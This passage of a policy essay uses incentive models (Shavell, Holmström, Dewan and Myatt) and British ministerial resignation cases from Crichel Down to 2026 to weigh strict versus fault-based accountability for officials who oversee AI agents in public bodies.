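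A good rule would also compare the office-holder's agency with others, even though the office-holder doesn't control what happens at those agencies. If twenty agencies used the same model and all had wrongful suspensions on the same weekend, the supplier's update would be the likely cause. If only one did, that agency's own instructions would be suspect.

### Strict liability and negligence

Accident law involves a similar choice between strict liability, under which people who cause an accident pay for the harm however careful they were, and negligence, under which they pay only if they took less than due care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules affect how carefully people act and how much of the risky activity they do.

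In the simplest case, only the injurer can reduce the risk. Drivers take due care under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents they still cause, so they ignore that risk and may take trips of little value. Under strict liability, they pay for those accidents too, so they drive only when a trip is worth more than its expected harm.

Shavell proves that when pedestrians can also reduce the risk, no rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives, since each would have to bear the whole loss. Benefit claimants can do little to reduce the risk from an agency's AI agent, so the simple case, where only one side can reduce the risk, fits their situation better.

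An agency's level of activity is how many AI agents it runs and how much work it gives them. Under a fault-based rule, a chief executive with good oversight could ignore the harm that oversight doesn't prevent when deciding whether to add another agent. A strict rule would make the chief executive take that harm into account. People who compare the rules only by their effect on care will miss this advantage.

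Shavell's result doesn't apply directly to resignations, though. Damages equal the harm and go to the victim. Losing the job is the same penalty for a minister whether the agent suspended 400 payments or 40,000, and it gives the claimants no compensation. Drivers also benefit from their own trips, whereas a minister personally receives very little of what an AI agent saves the public.

Shavell also assumes, for simplicity, that courts can always tell whether someone took due care. That is doubtful for AI agents, because people still disagree about what overseeing them well involves. *Acting with AI* (2026), which defends a fault-based approach to many AI harms, accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence about how the person and the system interacted is unavailable.

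### How good an inquiry has to be

An invented example shows how much depends on that evidence. Its figures are round guesses. Careful oversight takes 3 units of value a year from an office-holder and cuts the yearly chance of serious harm from 10% to 4%. Losing office takes 100 units from them.

Under the strict rule, a careless office-holder has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100), and a careful one has an expected loss of 4. Care therefore lowers the expected loss by 6, which is more than its burden of 3, so it is worth taking.

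Under the fault rule, an inquiry follows each harm. It detects poor oversight with probability *q* and wrongly finds fault with careful oversight 10% of the time. The expected loss is therefore 10*q* for a careless office-holder and 10% of 4, or 0.4, for a careful one.

| | Strict rule | Fault rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of a careless office-holder | 10 | 10*q* |
| Expected loss of a careful office-holder | 4 | 0.4 |
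| What care saves | 6 | 10*q* − 0.4 |
| Smallest benefit for which a careful office-holder deploys an agent | 7 | 3.4 |
| What a careful office-holder gains by trying to hide a harm | 50 | 5 |

The fault rule gives the stronger incentive only if 10*q* − 0.4 is greater than 6, so *q* must exceed 0.64. An inquiry can miss poor oversight a quarter of the time and still meet this threshold, but not half the time. The case for a strict rule is therefore strongest where outsiders cannot tell good oversight from bad.

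Holmström's likelihood ratio explains the figure. A careful office-holder has a 3.6% chance of suffering a harm and then being cleared. For a careless one the chance is 10% × (1 − *q*), which is also 3.6% when *q* is 0.64, so clearance after a harm is then no evidence of whether the person was careful. If *q* is lower, a person cleared after a harm is more likely to have been careless than the original odds implied, and removing them strengthens the incentive to take care. If *q* is higher, removing cleared people weakens that incentive, because a careful person is more likely than a careless one to suffer a harm and be cleared.

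However, the strongest available incentive isn't always necessary. The burden of care is only 3, so the fault rule makes care worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.34. When *q* is between 0.34 and 0.64, both rules produce careful oversight, but the strict rule removes ten times as many careful people. If the burden were 7, the strict rule would not produce careful oversight, and the fault rule would do so only if *q* were above 0.74.

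An office-holder may also be able to change *q*. Suppose an inquiry would catch poor oversight 70% of the time with good records, but only 30% of the time with bad ones. A careless office-holder who keeps bad records cuts their expected loss from 7 to 3. Taking care then reduces the expected loss by only 2.6, which is no longer enough to make it worthwhile. *Acting with AI* points out that in lawsuits, missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Unless missing logs count against the office-holder, a fault rule rewards people for not keeping logs.

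### Useful agents left unused, and harms left unreported

A strict rule also discourages careful people from using AI agents. Under that rule, a careful office-holder has to spend 3 on oversight and accept an expected loss of 4, so they deploy an agent only if it brings them more than 7. The threshold under the fault rule is 3.4.

Whether 7 is too high a threshold depends on how much a serious harm costs the public. If it costs the public 100, a carefully supervised agent has a true cost of 7, and the strict rule sets the right threshold. The fault rule then allows agents that do more harm than good, as Shavell would predict. If a serious harm costs the public only 25, the true cost is 4, and the strict rule excludes useful agents.

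Both figures count only benefits to the office-holder. An office-holder who receives a tenth of the agent's value to the public will deploy it only if that value exceeds 70 under the strict rule, or 34 under the fault rule. Officials who get little credit for a success and lose their jobs over a failure will be too cautious under either rule.

The strict rule's other large drawback is that it encourages office-holders to hide harm after it has happened. Suppose an attempt to hide it works half the time and carries no extra penalty. Under the strict rule, an office-holder loses 100 by disclosing the harm and an average of 50 by hiding it, so anyone gains 50 by hiding it. Under the fault rule, a careful office-holder who discloses the harm has only a 10% chance of losing office, so hiding it gains them 5. A careless one still gains 50*q*, where *q* is the chance that the inquiry catches poor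 oversight. If *q* is 90%, that gain is 45. The fault rule therefore reduces the incentive to hide harm mainly for people who supervised well.

Concealment also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. If every office-holder tries to hide harms and half succeed, the strict rule's expected penalty for a harm falls from 100 to 50. Taking care then lowers an office-holder's expected penalty by 3, which equals the burden of taking care.

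An extra penalty for failed concealment would help, but under the strict rule it would have to be at least 100, as much as losing the office. The person would already be losing the office, so the penalty would have to take another form, such as a lost pension or a ban from public posts. A penalty of 10 would be enough for a careful person under the fault rule. An outside body that held copies of the agent's logs could make concealment fail more often. If hiding worked only one time in ten, it would be worth 10 under the strict rule instead of 50.

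### When the job itself becomes less valuable

The example fixes the value of staying in office at 100, but a post is worth less to someone who expects to lose it soon anyway. Torun Dewan and David Myatt include this effect in their models of cabinet government.

*Scandal, protection, and recovery in the cabinet* (Dewan and Myatt, 2007) models a minister who decides how many new policies to pursue. More policies mean more scandals, which include policy failures as well as personal misconduct. The prime minister wants an active minister but gains popularity by sacking one hit by scandal. If a minister with a clean record has a scandal, the prime minister protects them with probability *p*. A second scandal ends the minister's career unless people have forgotten the first.

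If *p* is zero, the prime minister applies something close to strict answerability. Raising *p* makes ministers with clean records bolder, because they may keep their jobs after a single scandal. Ministers who have already used up their protection become more cautious. A higher *p* makes their jobs worth more, since they can hope to recover a clean record and be safe again, so they "sit tight" and avoid anything risky. Dewan and Myatt find that some protection is worthwhile if keeping a tainted minister does not reduce the government's popularity too much. An agency director who survived one failure of an AI agent might similarly refuse to approve any other agents, including good ones.

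Scandals that a minister cannot prevent shorten the minister's expected career, so the minister has less to lose and may "live for today" by pushing through risky policies. In the model, this always happens to tainted ministers, and to clean ones when *p* is below one half. Dewan and Myatt suggest it may help explain the Home Office's reputation as a graveyard for ministers, because one minister's risky reforms can go wrong under the next, who then expects a short stay and takes risks too.

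*The declining talent pool of government* (Dewan and Myatt, 2010) models ministers whose effort prevents scandals, which is closer to supervising an AI agent. The prime minister sacks a minister when a scandal's severity passes a threshold. A lower threshold makes ministers work harder on balance, although it also makes their jobs less valuable. Unavoidable scandals make them work less. In both models, a person with less to lose is harder to deter.

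Dewan and Myatt's method gives quite different results for the invented example. In their equations, the value of a post is its yearly benefit minus the yearly cost of effort, all divided by the yearly risk of losing it. Suppose the post brings 10 a year and the office-holder has a 10% yearly chance of leaving for unrelated reasons. With no resignation rule and no effort spent on care, the post is worth 10 ÷ 0.10, or 100. Under the strict rule, it is worth 7 ÷ 0.14 to a careful office-holder and 10 ÷ 0.20 to a careless one. Both come to 50, so the strict rule gives no reason to be careful. Under the fault rule, the post is worth about 67 to a careful office-holder, which is more than it is worth to a careless one once *q* exceeds about 0.49. The fault rule does better here partly because it keeps the post more valuable to careful office-holders, so they have more reason to protect it.

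Each sacking also shrinks the pool of possible replacements. In the talent-pool model, the government falls when it has nobody suitable left, so the prime minister tolerates worse scandals as the pool shrinks, and ministers respond by working less. Dewan and Myatt illustrate this with John Major's government, which lost several ministers to scandals after 1992 and then kept rebels whom Major openly despised, partly because he had so few people to replace them.

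An outside body that imposes stricter standards can make this worse. If existing standards are low, the prime minister may respond by keeping more people in reserve and demanding high performance from fewer of them. A public body with only two or three people who understand its AI agents could face the same problem if a law forced one of them out after every serious harm.

A threat to sack ministers stops working when the prime minister has no replacements left, because ministers know it won't be carried out. A promise to keep an official whom an inquiry has cleared is just as hard to keep when newspapers are demanding a resignation. If the prime minister gave in half the time, the benefit of taking care would be the average of its benefits under the two rules, and many careful people would lose their jobs even though the inquiry had cleared them.

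### Thousands of agents

A resignation rule that suits an agency with one AI agent may be useless in a department with thousands. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing serious harm, better oversight halves that chance, and the failures are independent. Under the strict rule, the office-holder must resign after a single harm.

| Number of agents | Chance of at least one harm, poor oversight | Chance with better oversight | What better oversight saves the office-holder |
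|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 24 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.3% | 0.7 |

With 10,000 agents, better oversight prevents about five serious harms a year, far more than in the smaller organizations, but the office-holder will almost certainly have to resign anyway. If better oversight still cost them 3 a year, the strict rule would make it worthwhile for them only in organizations with between about 60 and 7,000 agents.

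A higher threshold for resignation would restore the incentive to improve oversight. With 10,000 agents, poor oversight leads to an average of ten serious harms a year and better oversight to five. If the office-holder had to resign only after nine or more in a year, the chance of resignation would be about 67% with poor oversight and 7% with better oversight, a reduction of about 60 percentage points.

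Counting harms works less well when failures are not independent. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model, one bad update could cause thousands of harms in a day, and the count would be a poor measure of how well anyone had supervised the agents. A threshold based on severity, like the one in the talent-pool model, would suit such cases better if it measured something the office-holder could limit, such as how many people an agent harmed before somebody stopped it.

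### Whom to threaten

Several people can usually reduce the risk, and a threat against one of them affects the others. Winter's *Scapegoats and Optimal Allocation of Responsibility* models an organization in which everyone can see whether the people below them made an effort, but not whether the people above them did. In one example, three people look for an object hidden in one of 27 boxes arranged in a 3×3×3 cube. The lowest-ranking person must identify the layer, the next the row, and the most senior the column. Each can learn the right answer at a cost *c*, or guess with a one-in-three chance of being right.

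The smallest penalties that make all three pay for the information are 1.04*c* for the lowest-ranking person, 1.13*c* for the next and 1.5*c* for the most senior, where *c* is the cost of the information. If the lowest-ranking person guesses, the others see it and stop trying, so the chance of success falls to one in 27. The most senior person needs a larger penalty because nobody would notice their guess in time to stop trying, so the chance would fall only to one in three.

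This supports giving the most senior people the heaviest penalties, but only if they can see what their subordinates do. If nobody could see anyone else's effort, each person would need to face a penalty of at least 1.5*c*. A minister who cannot tell which AI agents are running in the department is closer to that case. Winter also finds that the heaviest penalties may fall on the middle ranks when punishing senior people harms the organization more and the organization can tolerate some failures. A department may lose least by sacrificing a director, even when the minister had more control.

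*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) explains why making a whole team responsible can leave nobody responsible. In the model, a principal wants to blame only the person who caused a failure, but sees only that the team failed. If all the members are responsible, the principal cannot tell who should have taken charge, so nobody has to fear blame and nobody takes charge. Naming one person solves the problem, but only if the principal cannot blame the others, because otherwise the principal must again guess who was at fault.

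The argument for a named owner with enough authority to get help from colleagues depends on those colleagues wanting to help when asked, which is plausible within a team but much less so for an outside supplier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the economics of accidents, that any party with nothing to lose will do too little to prevent harm. The two arguments are compatible if the agency names one owner for its own oversight and the contract makes the supplier pay for failures of the model.

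### What the model leaves out

In the worked example, office-holders care only about keeping their jobs. Some real office-holders would supervise an AI agent well because they care about the claimants, and a harsh rule might lead them to think about their own safety instead. Others have little to fear from resigning because they are about to retire or have a better-paid job waiting. The example also leaves out people who refuse the post because of the rule, and the possibility that a successor will be worse.

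It also gives the office-holder a single task. Holmström came to think that strong financial incentives within firms often do damage, because people neglect what the incentives don't measure. He cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. A named owner whose job depended on avoiding one large disaster might focus entirely on that and ignore an agent that wrongly stopped three or four payments every day.

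The director in the benefits example approved the agent six months before the harm and could have moved to another department by then. If a rule removes whoever holds the post on the day of the harm, a director who expects to leave before then has little reason to read the trial report. Holmström's principle suggests that people should still face consequences after changing posts if evidence about their decisions emerges later.

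Every figure in the example is a guess, and the choice between the rules depends on a few of them, especially how often an inquiry can recognise poor oversight and how often officials can hide a harm. Better estimates have to come from evidence on how long ministers stay in office, laboratory tests of accountability, and the experience of banks that already hold named managers answerable.

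## How British ministers have answered for their departments

British ministers have never known their resignation rule as precisely as everyone does in the models. According to the Institute for Government, the convention that ministers answer for their departments developed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as their work became more distinct from that of civil servants. Nobody wrote down when a minister had to resign, so politicians have argued about it case by case.

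The convention rested on a bargain in which officials kept their posts when the government changed and stayed out of public argument, and in return served each minister loyally. The minister took the credit for their successes and the criticism for their mistakes. If MPs had attacked officials by name, the officials would have had to defend themselves in public, and the next government might not have trusted them. An AI agent doesn't need this protection from public criticism, although the caseworkers who work with it may.

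The convention was easier to keep when departments were small. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Commons committee on public spending, told the Constitution Committee that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention began and had since grown to 34,000. She thought one minister could not be accountable for so many people. The Constitution Committee kept to the convention because it thought the alternative was worse, since a minister who could reply that somebody else had taken the decision would leave Parliament without an answer.

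### Crichel Down

Shortly before the Second World War, the Air Ministry bought 725 acres of downland in Dorset for a bombing range. It paid the three owners £8,346, and gave two of them another £3,760 for the damage to the rest of their estates. In 1950 the Air Ministry no longer needed the land and handed it to the Ministry of Agriculture. An independent body, the Agricultural Land Commission, advised the Ministry of Agriculture to equip the land as a single farm. In June 1952 Commander Toby Marten, whose wife had inherited one of the estates, asked to buy the family's part back.

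Sir Thomas Dugdale, the agriculture minister, asked the commission to look again and sent his junior minister, Lord Carrington, to inspect the land. Both favoured the single farm. Late in 1952 Dugdale agreed, because Britain was still short of food, and the ministry arranged to sell the land to the Commissioners of Crown Lands, who managed the monarch's hereditary estates. The commissioners already had a tenant in mind. Other people had applied to rent the land and been promised consideration, but those handling the sale learned of the promises only after the commissioners felt morally bound to their tenant.

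In October 1953, after hearing rumours of corruption, Dugdale decided to hold a public inquiry under a barrister, Sir Andrew Clark. Clark found no bribery or personal dishonesty but criticised five officials. He excused Dugdale from responsibility for what The Spectator's *At Westminster* called the "muddles and evasions", though *At Westminster* still described the minister as having lacked acuteness.

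When the Commons debated the inquiry on 20 July 1954, Dugdale accepted full responsibility for his officials' mistakes and inefficiency (Hansard, 1954). He ended his speech by announcing that he had resigned "as the Minister responsible during this period". The most senior of the five officials, the permanent commissioner of Crown Lands, moved to other duties. Three others had already left the work in question, and a committee recommended no action against them.

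Dugdale said that he had taken the main decision himself, with "the main facts before me", and that he was still confident it had been right. His officials had wrongly told him that the two largest owners had sold their land voluntarily, but he had not thought the point decisive. He therefore had causal responsibility for the refusal to sell the land back, if not for the way officials treated the other applicants. People usually say instead, as the Institute for Government does, that he resigned over things his officials did without his knowledge.

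Dugdale had also lost the support of his own party. Many Conservative backbenchers wanted the state to return land it no longer needed, and he announced a new policy of doing so in his resignation speech. George Brown, for Labour, said that the backbenchers had "hunted and harassed" him. Labour had an interest in saying so, but The Spectator (1954) also reported that Conservatives felt guilty about how roughly they had forced him out. I. F. Nicolson's book *The Mystery of Crichel Down* (1986) suggests that Dugdale sided with his officials and left because the government had accepted Clark's criticisms of them.

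Crichel Down is therefore a poor precedent for strict answerability. Another Labour MP, Herbert Morrison, asked during the debate why the junior ministers, who had handled the matter day to day, had stayed in office. Carrington had offered to resign, but the government kept him.

### When a minister must defend an official

The home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, closed the debate by setting out what a minister owes an official in four kinds of case. The last column applies each case to the benefits agency.

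| What the official did | What the minister should do | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the minister's explicit order | Protect the official | The minister had ordered the agency to suspend anyone who did not reply within a day |
| Acted properly under the minister's policy | Protect and defend the official | The caseworker suspended a claimant who had ignored several letters, as the policy required |
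| Made a mistake or caused a delay that did not involve important policy or seriously affect individual rights | Accept responsibility, promise to correct it, and not expose the official to public criticism | The caseworker sent fifty routine letters a week late |
| Did something reprehensible that the minister did not know about and disapproves of | Account to Parliament, with no duty to defend the official | The caseworker secretly switched off a check that the minister had ordered |

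The original benefits example fits none of these categories. Four thousand people lost money they had a right to, which is too serious for the third category. The fourth doesn't apply because a caseworker who honestly trusted the screen did nothing reprehensible. An AI agent's own mistake is even harder to place, since there may be no official whom the minister could defend or disown.

Maxwell Fyfe insisted that even in the fourth kind of case the minister remained responsible to Parliament, and that only the minister could tell it what had happened. He did not say when a minister had to resign. The rules that came out of Crichel Down are about defending, correcting and explaining, although people often cite the case as the leading authority on ministerial resignation.

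He also answered the objection that departments had become too big for one person to follow. He said a minister could give standing instructions and make rules to ensure that important, difficult or politically dangerous matters came to the minister's attention. In the same way, the agency could have told its AI agent to refer any large batch of suspensions to a senior person.

### Carrington went and Prior stayed

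Carrington faced the question of resignation again 28 years later, when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. He left the Foreign Office three days later with two of his junior ministers. He accepted responsibility for the failure to foresee the invasion, although he had repeatedly asked the defence secretary, John Nott, not to withdraw the patrol ship HMS *Endurance* from the South Atlantic. Nott also offered to resign, but Margaret Thatcher refused.

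Nobody had yet investigated the failure when Carrington resigned. The following January, a committee under Lord Franks criticised parts of the government's handling but did not blame the government for Argentina's decision to invade. Under a fault-based rule, Carrington might have kept his job. But an inquiry would have taken months, Conservative MPs were furious, and the fleet was already sailing. His resignation gave Thatcher a way to calm her party at the start of a war, a reason that had little to do with whether he was at fault.

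James Prior, the Northern Ireland secretary, stayed in office after 38 republican prisoners escaped from the Maze prison near Belfast in September 1983 and a prison officer died. Prior told the Commons that he would resign if the inquiry showed that one of his policies had caused the escape, or that he had failed to do something he should have done. Sir James Hennessy, the chief inspector of prisons, reported in January 1984 and laid most of the blame on the prison's managers and staff. The governor resigned. Enoch Powell, a Unionist MP, objected that a minister is responsible for how a department is run as well as for its policies.

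Prior had at least stated his test before he knew the result, which few ministers do. But the test suited him, because prisoners generally escape when somebody fails to search a lorry or guard a gate, and an inquiry will find that operational mistake first. To find the minister at fault, it has to go on to examine why the staff were too few, too badly trained or too frightened to do their jobs, and whether anyone had told him.

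### Howard, Lewis and the 1995 prison escapes

By the time of the next famous escapes, the government had built the line between policy and operations into the structure of the civil service. Under the Next Steps programme, which began in 1988, departments moved much of their day-to-day work into executive agencies. Each agency had a chief executive, performance targets, and a published framework document describing the powers the minister had delegated. *Tell us where the buck stops*, in The Independent, recalled Thatcher's promise that this would not change accountability and that ministers would continue to account to Parliament for all their departments' work.

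In practice, MPs began to get answers from officials rather than ministers. In February 1995 an MP asked the home secretary who had removed the governor of Parkhurst prison. A junior minister replied that responsibility lay with the head of the Prison Service, and Hansard (1995) printed a letter from the head of the service in place of a minister's answer.

The Prison Service had become an agency in 1993 on the advice of Admiral Sir Raymond Lygo. Lygo warned, in a passage quoted by the service's later director of operations, Spurr, that success would depend on whether ministers could let the service run almost autonomously while remaining responsible to Parliament for it. The government chose Derek Lewis to run the service. He had turned round media companies but had never worked in a prison or a government department. He met 15 of his 16 targets in the first year and received a bonus.

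In September 1994 six of the most dangerous prisoners in the country, five of them IRA members, broke out of Whitemoor prison and shot a guard. In January 1995 three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst prison and stayed free for five days. Michael Howard, the home secretary, refused to resign. He said that the escapes were operational failures and that he was responsible only for policy.

General Sir John Learmont, who investigated, found that Parkhurst's staff had disregarded the service's own security manual, and he traced some of the causes to headquarters. When Howard presented the report in October 1995, he told MPs that Learmont's criticism went no higher than the Prisons Board, the service's top managers, and that no policy decision of his had caused the escape. Howard then announced that Lewis had "ceased to hold his post with effect from today" (Hansard, 1995).

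Howard had first suggested that Lewis leave by agreement at the end of the year, but Lewis refused. In a letter published as *Your objectives were achieved*, Lewis (1995) pointed out that the service had met every objective Howard had set for it the previous year. He sued for wrongful dismissal, and the Home Office settled for £280,000. *Political Responsibility for UK Prison Security* (1998) called the sacking and the lawsuit unprecedented.

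Much of the argument was about how far Howard had run the prisons himself. Jack Straw, Labour's home affairs spokesman, read out figures from Learmont's report. In 83 working days the Prison Service had sent ministers 1,000 documents, including 137 full submissions. Officials had repeatedly called Lewis away to advise ministers while he was giving evidence to Learmont. Straw said it would be irresponsible to demand a minister's resignation simply because prisoners had escaped, but he objected to a minister who interfered constantly and then said somebody else was responsible for the results.

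The sharpest dispute was over the removal of the Parkhurst governor, John Marriott. Lewis and Howard both said at the time that Lewis had made the decision. The day after Lewis lost his job, Tony Blair alleged in the Commons that Howard had told Lewis to suspend Marriott at once and had threatened to order it when Lewis objected (Hansard, 1995). Howard denied applying that pressure. The Independent's *Heat but no light in the Commons* concluded that a full debate had left nobody nearer to knowing who was telling the truth. In 1997 Ann Widdecombe, who had been Howard's prisons minister, took Lewis's side and accused Howard of misleading Parliament. Howard had kept his office until the government fell, but she probably ended his chance of becoming party leader that year.

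Howard had a reasonable reply to the figures about paperwork. He could not answer to Parliament for the prisons unless officials told him what was happening in them, and asking for a report is not the same as giving an order. But if asking questions makes ministers answerable for operations, ministers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to ask fewer. A rule that punished people only for what they knew would give the named owner of an AI agent the same reason to ask fewer questions.

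### Whether the distinction can work

In *The Bureaucrat Who Fell Under a Bus*, Charles Polidano (1999) thinks critics have drawn too much from the Lewis affair. Robin Mountfield, a senior civil servant, counted serious problems in only two of 124 agencies, the Prison Service and the Child Support Agency. Most of the others received few or no questions from MPs, and their chief executives seldom met the minister. Even at the Benefits Agency, where ministers had once involved themselves in the use of glass screens in local offices, officials could usually sort parliamentary questions into policy and operations without much trouble.

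The distinction between policy and operations predates the agencies. Prior relied on it in 1983. Two IRA suspects escaped from Brixton prison in 1991, before the Prison Service became an agency. A government document in the Northern Ireland public records, PRONI (1991), quotes the chief inspector of prisons as blaming "operational failures and not failures of policy".

Polidano's evidence is good on the everyday running of agencies but less reassuring about disasters, because separating policy from operations is easier in routine work than when assigning blame after a scandal. In the benefits example, how long the agent should wait for a reply looks like an operational detail. But it also determines who loses their income, and a minister who had announced a one-day waiting period in a speech would have called it policy. Since nobody in the example chose the period, the minister can call the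 omission operational and the chief executive can call it a gap in the policy.

Within weeks of winning the 1997 election, the Labour government told the Lords that Home Office ministers would again answer all questions about prisons, because letting officials do it had been "a bad practice" (Hansard, 1997). This restored the minister's duty to explain but left the question of resignation unsettled.

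Theresa May used a similar defence as home secretary in 2011, when it emerged that border officials had relaxed checks on people entering the country. She told the Commons that Brodie Clark, the head of the UK Border Force, had gone further than the trial she had approved. The political scientist Matthew Flinders told Chambers, a journalist at *Civil Service World*, that May did not have to take responsibility for something she had not known about and could not have known about. Clark disputed her account and resigned. As in 1995, the minister stayed in office, and the official later settled a claim against the Home Office.

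### The Scott report and the 1997 resolutions

A minister who pleads ignorance is asking Parliament to trust the minister's own account of who knew what. Sir Richard Scott, a judge, led an inquiry into a case in which ministers' accounts were unreliable. Ministers had quietly relaxed the guidelines on exporting machine tools to Iraq but kept telling MPs that the policy was unchanged. The inquiry followed the collapse in 1992 of the trial of three businessmen accused of exporting such tools illegally. A former minister's evidence had undermined the case that they had deceived the government.

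Scott reported in February 1996 that ministers' answers had misled Parliament, but he accepted that William Waldegrave, who had signed many of them, had not intended to deceive anyone. No minister resigned, and Polidano notes that no official was penalised either.

Scott did not think ministers should take the blame for everything, but he proposed that those who want to escape blame because they did not know about a failure should accept a greater duty to be open about it. The idea would work well for an organization that uses AI agents, since a chief executive who claims ignorance could be required to hand over the agent's records before anyone accepts the excuse.

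Both Houses of Parliament passed resolutions on ministerial accountability in March 1997, prompted by Scott's findings and Lewis's dismissal. The resolutions require ministers to account for the policies, decisions and actions of their departments and agencies, to give Parliament accurate information, and to correct mistakes at the earliest opportunity. The Constitution Committee regards them as important because they turned an unwritten convention into a rule that only Parliament can change. Because the resolutions name agencies, they also made it harder for a minister to refuse to explain an operational failure. But they say that ministers should offer to resign only for knowingly misleading Parliament, so a minister whose department has done great harm can comply by giving a truthful account of it.

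### Byers, Morris and the idea of role responsibility

Two ministerial resignations in 2002 seemed to break with earlier practice. Stephen Byers resigned as transport secretary in May. He had forced Railtrack, the company that owned the rail network, into insolvency proceedings, and his special adviser, Jo Moore, had told colleagues on 11 September 2001 that it was a good day to bury bad news. A long public row with the department's head of communications followed. Byers said he was leaving because staying would damage the government.

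Estelle Morris resigned as education secretary in October 2002. Examiners had changed the grades of some A-levels, the exams that decide university places, and thousands of students' results had come into doubt. Few people thought Morris had caused the grading problem, and she had already dismissed the chairman of the exam regulator. Her department had also missed its targets for literacy and numeracy. She told Tony Blair that she was good at dealing with teachers but less good at strategic management of a huge department, and that she had not been as effective as she should have been.

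The legal scholar Diana Woodhouse argued in *UK Ministerial Responsibility in 2002* (2004) that the two cases might mark a move from causal responsibility to role responsibility. Under the causal view, which had protected Prior and Howard, ministers resign only if their own decisions caused the failure. Under the role view, they are judged on how well they have run the department and kept the public's confidence.

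This is different from strict answerability, although people sometimes use the same words for both. tutor2u, a teaching site, uses "role responsibility" for the older expectation that ministers resign over a department's errors even when they are not personally responsible. On Woodhouse's view, ministers can defend themselves by showing how they did the job. A chief executive who had insisted on a proper trial of the benefits agent, read the results and set a limit on suspensions would have done the job well, even if the agent still went wrong. Knowing little about the weekend would not excuse a chief executive who had asked for none of this, because they would still have done the job badly.

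That standard is much better for organizations with AI agents than asking whose decision caused the harm, but there is little evidence that it describes British politics. Byers had credibility problems of his own, and he left because of the damage to the government. Morris judged herself more harshly than most ministers would, and the prime minister had not asked her to go.

Amber Rudd's resignation as home secretary in April 2018 fits the role view badly. The Home Office had been treating people who had come legally from the Caribbean decades earlier as illegal immigrants. Some lost jobs, homes or benefits because they could not produce documents that the government had never required them to keep, and officials detained or deported others. The policies behind the Windrush scandal, as it became known, dated largely from Theresa May's time as home secretary. Rudd apologised for the scandal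 but stayed in office. She resigned only after wrongly telling a Commons committee that the department had no targets for removing illegal immigrants, and she gave inadvertently misleading the committee as her reason.

Jill Rutter, in *The new doctrine of ministerial irresponsibility*, draws the opposite conclusion to Woodhouse. She thinks ministers now leave for misleading Parliament but not for large policy mistakes or bad administration, and she points out that neither May nor Rudd resigned over Windrush itself. Rudd left over a false statement about removal targets rather than the wrongful removals. Gavin Williamson also stayed in office after the exam algorithm failed in 2020, which supports Rutter's view.

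### Recent cases and the present code

In October 2025 Chelmsford prison mistakenly released Hadush Kebatu, a convicted sex offender it should have sent to an immigration removal centre. Five days later Wandsworth prison released another man by mistake. David Lammy, who had been justice secretary for less than two months, explained the first release to the Commons, ordered an independent investigation and introduced extra checks. The Prison Service took an officer off release duties. Lammy did not resign over either release. Mistaken releases had more than doubled before he took office, to 262 in the year to March 2025.

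The main dispute of April 2026 was about what the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had known about the security vetting of Peter Mandelson, whom he had appointed ambassador to the United States. The New Statesman (2026) judged that Starmer had been "genuinely in the dark" about the vetting process, but this did little to calm his own MPs. He told the Commons that Sir Olly Robbins, who had taken over as head of the Foreign Office, had been clear that nobody put pressure on him to make the appointment. The next day an MP, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), quoted Robbins as saying that his office had been under "constant pressure", though Robbins had added that the department had not bowed to it. The MP wanted ministers to correct the record. The dispute over the vetting failure was now partly about whether Starmer had described the evidence accurately.

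The written rules encourage that shift. The Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* requires ministers to comply with Parliament's rules on accountability, and it repeats that those who knowingly mislead Parliament should offer to resign. It has no equivalent sentence for a minister whose department causes serious harm. In June 2026, responding to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Ministerial Statements and the Ministerial Code* (2026), the government agreed to broaden the code's language on accountability. But it refused to replace "should" with "must" and resisted giving Parliament a part in rewriting the code. The Cabinet Office updated the code later that month, but only to restore some missing text.

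Changes to severance pay in October 2025 may matter more to a minister deciding whether to resign. Until then, ministers could collect a payment on leaving even if they had been forced out or soon returned to government.

### What a few famous cases leave out

Dugdale and Carrington are taught to students because they resigned, and Howard because he conspicuously did not. The teaching leaves out ministers whose departments failed without anyone demanding a resignation. A list of well-known cases therefore cannot show how likely a minister is to leave after a serious failure. Estimating that requires counting the failures as well as the departures.

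The reasons for a resignation are hard to separate even within a single case. Dugdale had made a decision his party hated, his officials had behaved badly, and he may have disagreed with his colleagues about both. Any of these might have been enough to make him resign. Ministers also choose which reason to give in public, and accepting responsibility sounds better than admitting they have lost their party's support.

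The consequences of leaving also varied. Rudd was back in the cabinet within seven months and Carrington became secretary general of NATO in 1984, but Lewis did not return to the Prison Service. The worked example of a resignation rule uses an invented figure of 100 for the loss of office, which obscures these differences.

The cases also cannot show whether a resignation made anything safer. Escapes from English prisons fell steeply in the years after Lewis's removal, but the service was also installing the fences and cameras and introducing the search procedures that the inquiries had recommended. Lewis had written in his letter to Howard that much of that work was already finished or planned.

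## What counts of ministerial resignations show

People have long complained that British ministers no longer resign when their departments fail. In 1967 Ronald Butt of the Sunday Times thought this "lamentably true", and The Spectator's *Robens and the responsibility myth* (1967) argued against him. Testing the complaint requires counting both the ministers who left office and those who stayed despite demands to resign.

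### The century before Crichel Down

In a study published in 1956, the political scientist S. E. Finer examined the ministerial resignations of 1855 to 1955. He found no strict rule that ministers lose office for any misdeed or neglect by their civil servants unless they can prove it was beyond their knowledge and control. K. C. Wheare, in *Maladministration and its remedies* (1973), quotes Finer's conclusion that a minister fell if he was yielding, the prime minister was unbending and the party was "out for blood", however serious or trivial the reason.

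A minister whose party had a majority was usually safe unless he had seriously alienated his own backbenchers. Even then, the prime minister could save him with a well-timed reshuffle, or the minister could refuse to go. A few who resigned soon had another post. Finer, quoted in The Spectator, called the penalty "indiscriminate" because who suffered it did not depend on the circumstances or gravity of the offence.

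Wheare thought a strict rule would defeat itself because nobody could admit an error. He compared it to a legal system in which death was the only punishment, so nobody would ever be convicted.

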